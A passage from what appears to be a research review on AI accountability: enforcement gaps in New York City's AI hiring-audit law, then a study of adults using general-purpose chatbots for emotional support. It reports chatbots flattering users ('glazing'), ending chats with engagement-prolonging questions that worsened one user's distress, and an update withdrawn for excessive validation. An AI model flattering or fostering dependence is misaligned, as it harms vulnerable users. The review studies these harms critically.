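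The team spent hundreds of hours finding the audits because the city keeps no public collection of them. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the record researchers would need to see whether a tool had improved. The team found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Like the low rate in *Null Compliance*, this figure is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of those companies the law covers.

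### The state's review of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, largely by responding to complaints. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. That December, the New York State Comptroller released an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, calling its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

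*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one. This is the best evidence so far that some of the missing disclosures are violations and don't just come from employers the law doesn't cover. It doesn't establish a citywide rate, because the sample was small and the violations weren't confirmed. Null compliance hampers the regulator as well as researchers. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

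The Comptroller made 13 recommendations and the city promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells audits under the law, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. In January 2026, the law firm DLA Piper also told employers to prepare for stricter enforcement.

### The law as a first step

One auditor compared the law to the first pancake in the pan, which always comes out badly, and said that "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better". Wright and colleagues also make a case for the law, arguing that an employer who has to commission an audit must find out what its software does, measure the results and consider whether it needs the software at all. Some auditors saw this happen. One told Groves and colleagues that the audits had got clients thinking about responsible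 AI. Another said that a written document helped a company's wider staff see that they could have a say in how it used AI.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. That leaves fewer people for biased software to reject, but it may not reduce discrimination, since the human recruiters who take over can be biased too, and Local Law 144 doesn't require audits of them. Wright and colleagues concede that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

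The argument that the law is a first step draws more support from what researchers and regulators have learned from it than from any benefit to applicants so far. Wright and colleagues want future laws to cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. This would remove most of the uncertainty about who has to publish. Both they and Gerchick and colleagues want a public collection of audits in a standard format.

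Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio, which would give bad results a consequence they now lack. But it would also give employers more reason to choose flattering data, which the interviews suggest is already easy. A minimum would probably work only if auditors could get complete records from vendors and someone checked the auditors' work.

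## Chatbots used for emotional support

Vecchione's recent research is about people who confide in chatbots and about who should be accountable for the effects. Under New York's hiring law, an audit can focus on whether software passes an applicant to the next round. A general-purpose chatbot has no single decision to audit. People use the same product to write emails and to talk about a divorce, and its maker may have advertised it only for drafting emails.

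*Artificial intelligence is mental* (Vecchione and Singh, 2025), a commentary in *Big Data & Society*, discusses how users interact with chatbots, what happens to therapists' work, and regulation. In a blog post about it, *AI is Mental*, Vecchione and Singh warn that therapists may end up reviewing transcripts and stepping in when the software fails, which would leave less time for long relationships with patients. Clinicians disagree about this prediction. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that 38% of psychologists in a 2025 survey worried that AI could make some or all of their duties obsolete. Some of the clinicians Mills Rodrigo spoke to thought their jobs were safe because demand for therapy far exceeds supply.

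By August 2025 the team had finished a first round of interviews. *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* (Vecchione, 2025) describes people who opened a chatbot during a panic attack at 2 a.m., and others who used it as a kind of journal. Many told it things they were ashamed to tell a friend or even a therapist. Vecchione placed their attitudes to the risks on a grid, according to how much they understood about the system and how much they cared about ethics and privacy. Some knew little and worried, while others knew a lot and accepted the risk in exchange for access. A third group cared but felt they could do nothing about the risks.

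In *All the Lonely People*, Garofalo and Vecchione (2025) object to treating attachment to a chatbot as a sickness, because participants often began interviews by saying they knew the chatbot wasn't real. Avoiding that label is a sensible way to get people to talk openly, but it doesn't show whether the attachment is good for them.

### The study of 18 users

Vecchione, Ye and colleagues report the full results in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026). They recruited 18 adults in the United States through flyers, a TikTok video, and professional and community networks. All already used a chatbot at least once a week for their mental or emotional health. Users of purpose-built therapy apps could also join, but every participant used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

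The study ran for six months. All 18 participants gave an initial interview, and eight then kept a diary for four weeks, recording when and why they used a chatbot and what happened. Seven people joined focus groups and eight gave exit interviews. The Internet Society Foundation paid for the research, with some support from the ARIA institute, so the money did not come directly from chatbot companies.

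Participants valued having someone to "talk" to at any hour, at little or no cost, without feeling judged. One couldn't afford $200 for therapy, or even the reduced rate an online service had offered. A remote worker with few outside contacts relied on Claude as a "pseudo friend". Another participant, who had moved to the United States, used ChatGPT to make sense of American culture. For most participants, the chatbot filled gaps between other kinds of support without replacing that support.

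Most participants had started using chatbots for work, school or planning. Relational drift, a term borrowed from the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei, is the gradual change of a chatbot's role from practical tool to confidant. One participant couldn't remember how the change had started and noticed it only when a conversation upset her more than she expected.

Many users also complained of sycophancy, the chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter them, which they called "glazing". Some wrote standing instructions telling the chatbot to stop. One woman said the chatbot's constant questions "really made me spiral worse" during a bad period, and that talking to a human therapist resolved the problem. Sessions recorded in the diaries lasted from 15 minutes to four hours.

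Participants also told chatbots about diagnoses, traumas and money troubles. American health privacy law generally doesn't protect what people tell a chatbot, and a court can demand the records. The paper reuses the grid from the 2025 essay and reports that people who knew more about data practices weren't reliably more worried or more careful. A sample of 18 people is too small to measure that relationship, but it does show that someone can understand the risk and carry on.

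### P1 and the change of model

The paper's most detailed case is a man identified as P1, who had stopped going to therapy partly because of the cost. He used a chatbot to examine his thoughts and found it made him feel less lonely. Over several months he built a persona and began a romantic relationship with her. He knew he was talking to software, but his heart rate still rose when they talked. After regularly chatting for hours, he cut back and noticed "a little bit of withdrawal". He came to think of his use as an addiction.

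Then OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model P1 had been using. He said the change had "lobotomized" the persona, who now told him there were things they couldn't talk about. He tried to move her to another platform but got only "a xerox of a Xerox".

Vecchione and colleagues emphasize that he had no say in the change and no record of what the company had altered. But his case complicates the argument for stricter limits on chatbots. Limits like the new refusals might have kept him from becoming so attached, yet the refusals were part of what hurt him. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) also points to emerging evidence that abrupt refusals cause distress. A limit set from the start would probably do less damage than one introduced in the middle of a relationship.

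The authors use accounts like these to argue that companies can foresee the harm and should be held responsible for how they design chatbots and for the business incentives behind the design. They say people turn to chatbots because other care is missing or unaffordable, and features such as flattery and human-like warmth then deepen their reliance. The resulting harm builds up over weeks, so tests of single replies miss it.

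### The shortage of care

Mental health care is in short supply. The paper cites an average wait of 48 days for behavioral health services in 2025 and a 2022 survey in which 60% of therapists were taking no new patients. Many people use chatbots for support. Scholars at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 American adults had used LLMs for mental health.

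It's less clear how much the shortage of care explains why people use chatbots for emotional support. If people drift from drafting emails to discussing their marriages without noticing, someone with an excellent therapist could too. Some participants did use chatbots between therapy sessions. Shame or the fear of burdening friends held others back, and cheaper therapy would only partly help them. The study had no comparison group of people with easy access to care, so it can't separate these causes.

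Evidence from more serious cases also suggests that many people don't start out looking for care. Mills Rodrigo describes the Human Line Project, which has collected almost 450 accounts of delusions linked to chatbots. Its founder estimates that only about 5% of those conversations began with someone seeking therapy. The accounts are self-submitted, so the figure may not hold for other users, but it is more consistent with relational drift than with a search for affordable treatment.

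### Design and business motives

Several participants thought that chatbots were designed to keep them talking. One said that every chat ended with a series of questions, and another that the system "won't let you have the last word". The paper's claim that chatbots are "optimized" for engagement goes further than this evidence, which comes from interviews with users, not with the people who design the products. Closing questions might be meant to keep people on the app, or they might be there because people who rated the model's answers in training liked them. The financial motive is also mixed, because a subscriber who pays $20 a month and chats for four hours a day costs more to serve than one who chats for ten minutes, but may be less likely to cancel.

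The authors acknowledge that sycophancy may come from training rather than a decision to flatter people. They think intent matters less than whether a company could foresee the problem and acted on it. OpenAI's account supports this narrower point. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update after users complained of excessive validation, and it later wrote that the problem "was not treated as a launch-blocking safety concern".

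The evidence for the effects of these features is better than the evidence for the motives behind them. Vecchione and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher, which found that training models to be warm made them more sycophantic, especially when users revealed that they were vulnerable. In a longer experiment by Ibrahim and others, people exposed to sycophantic AI over time became less satisfied with real social interactions and less inclined to ask friends and family for advice. Unlike 18 interviews, an experiment can separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the loneliness that led someone to it.

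### Tests of long conversations

Vecchione and colleagues say that existing safety tests mostly examine single replies. This was true of much of the field, but newer tests simulate whole conversations. For *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) had one LLM play a person who might be suicidal and talk with the chatbot being tested. A separate LLM then rated the conversation using clinicians' criteria, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it and guided the person to human help. Its ratings matched clinicians' ratings about as closely as the clinicians' ratings matched one another.

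*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method and also covers self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. It tested 33 models in 125 configurations, which differed in instructions and reasoning settings. The best scored above 95 out of 100 on handling risk, and the worst scored 52. Nearly all recognized danger and responded supportively, but the weaker ones often failed to ask the questions needed to understand the danger. Both teams include people who work for mental health companies, so they may benefit if the industry adopts their tests.

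The table compares these tests with the diary study.

| | Belli and colleagues | Vowels and colleagues | Vecchione and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 simulated people | 200 simulated cases | 18 real people |
| Subject | Suicide risk | Four kinds of risk, plus cases with none | Everyday emotional support |
| Length | Up to 30 turns | Up to 20 turns | Six months, with four weeks of diaries |
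| Link between conversations | None | None | Continuing use of the same products |
| Assessment | LLM applying clinicians' criteria | LLM applying clinicians' criteria | Researchers interpreting interviews, diaries and some transcripts |

Neither test could have detected what happened to P1. Twenty turns would probably cover only the start of a four-hour session, and both tests start each conversation from scratch. They also test the underlying model rather than the consumer product, which may remember earlier chats. Vowels and colleagues say that long-term use needs further study. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), by contrast, is about boundaries more than crises. Its 50 patients moved from everyday matters to requests that tested the chatbot's limits, but they were still simulated.

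In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), participants rated their relationship with an AI system after each of several sessions. Those who felt that it remembered them tended to disclose more in the next session. Some sudden declines in the relationship were easier to predict from changes in earlier sessions than to detect as they happened. These findings suggest that what happens between conversations matters, and they support following users over time, although the study measured relationships, not harm.

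*Engagement-Optimized Care* does not measure whether anyone's mental health got worse. None of its authors is a licensed clinician, and they make no claims about clinical outcomes. They describe harm from participants' accounts, and benefits could build up over the same weeks as the harm. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions, also found both support and dependency.

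The authors are also too dismissive of crisis detection when they call it a "liability-first approach to care". Belli and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that 1.2 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent while using ChatGPT. At that scale, it makes sense to test for crises first, even if the tests shouldn't stop there.

### Limits on design

The paper recommends that chatbots challenge users more, respect their decision to stop, and become less engaging when a conversation grows long or repetitive. It also recommends that companies treat sycophancy and patterns that create dependency as safety failures. Under its proposals, heavy users in serious distress would be able to move to human help. Companies would have to document every model change, report incidents to state attorneys general, and give independent researchers access to data. Publicly funded evaluators would test the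 systems, and companies whose products behave harmfully could face fines or lose access to the market.

Some of these measures conflict with other parts of the argument. If someone uses a chatbot because they have no one else, making it less engaging after an hour may leave them with nothing, and the paper doesn't say who would provide the missing care. Moving people to human help also requires humans to provide it, and those may well be therapists in the oversight role that Vecchione and Singh warned about in 2025. Researchers would also need records of intimate conversations, which the paper proposes to manage by strictly limiting what companies keep and who can see it.

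California and New York require companion chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. The authors doubt that this will do much, since their participants knew they were talking to software and continued anyway. In *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, Oduro (2026), a policy manager at Data & Society, uses the institute's research to make the same objection and recommends many of the same limits on design.

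The sample is a particularly poor guide to this question. The researchers acknowledge that volunteers may be unusually reflective about their use, and they screened out anyone in acute distress. Someone who believes a chatbot is conscious is probably less likely to answer a flyer for a study of chatbot use. The interviews are good evidence that a notice would have done little for these 18 people, but they can't rule out that it would help someone who is losing touch with reality.

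The paper's authors acknowledge several other limits. All participants lived in the United States, where insurance and the cost of therapy affect people's choices, and keeping a diary may have changed how they used chatbots. The authors also began with the view that current AI governance is inadequate, and ask readers to take this into account.

### The comment to the FDA

The FDA regulates medical devices, and whether software counts as one depends largely on its intended use, which a company can influence by how it describes its product. In their December 2025 *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, Singh, Vecchione and colleagues argued that the agency should look at how people actually use chatbots. They wrote that many developers deliberately call their products wellness or companionship tools to avoid the rules for devices. Employers had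 a similar way to avoid New York's hiring law.

Mills Rodrigo reports that Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee have banned AI systems designed for mental health treatment, but that the bans don't cover general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. Everyone in Vecchione's study used general-purpose products.

Regulating products by how people use them requires deciding where to stop, since people also get comfort from novels and search engines. The comment focuses on chatbots that imitate a clinician or deliver structured therapy. That boundary is workable but would probably exclude P1's romantic companion and many of the conversations people drift into. A broader rule would cover them but might also treat every general-purpose chatbot as a medical device.

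An FDA advisory committee had already considered AI therapy chatbots for depression in November 2025. According to Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025), the committee's recommendations included tracking engagement and outcomes over time to detect overuse, and mandatory reporting of incidents. These measures are close to what Vecchione and her co-authors want, but they would apply only to products that the FDA regulates as devices.

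### The case against limits on sycophancy and time

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, opposes several of these ideas. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (ITIF, 2026) concerns children, while Vecchione's participants were all adults, but many of its objections would also apply to adults. ITIF tells legislators not to "scapegoat" sycophancy, which it considers too vague to ban because users differ on what is polite and what is flattery. It also opposes mandatory time limits and rejects the word "addiction" as unsupported by research. It argues that banning chatbots for minors would cut them off from support that is available at any hour.

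The complaint about vagueness is a good one, because a rule that a chatbot must stop asking questions when told to would be easier to enforce than a rule against excessive agreement. ITIF is less convincing when it cites a study in *Science* showing that users prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad. People can prefer something that harms them, and Vecchione and colleagues cite what appears to be the same study as evidence that sycophancy promotes dependence. ITIF also cites Anthropic's finding that only 9% of its own chatbot's answers were sycophantic. Even at that rate, someone who uses the chatbot every day would get a sycophantic answer at least two or three times a month.

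ITIF and Vecchione's team agree that warning labels do little, though for different reasons. ITIF expects people to click past them, while Vecchione's participants already knew the information the labels would contain. ITIF would rely heavily on parental controls, including optional time limits and restrictions on sycophantic language. Adults would have to set such limits for themselves, as several of Vecchione's participants tried to do. One told the chatbot to stop asking questions, and it replied that it wouldn't bother her anymore.
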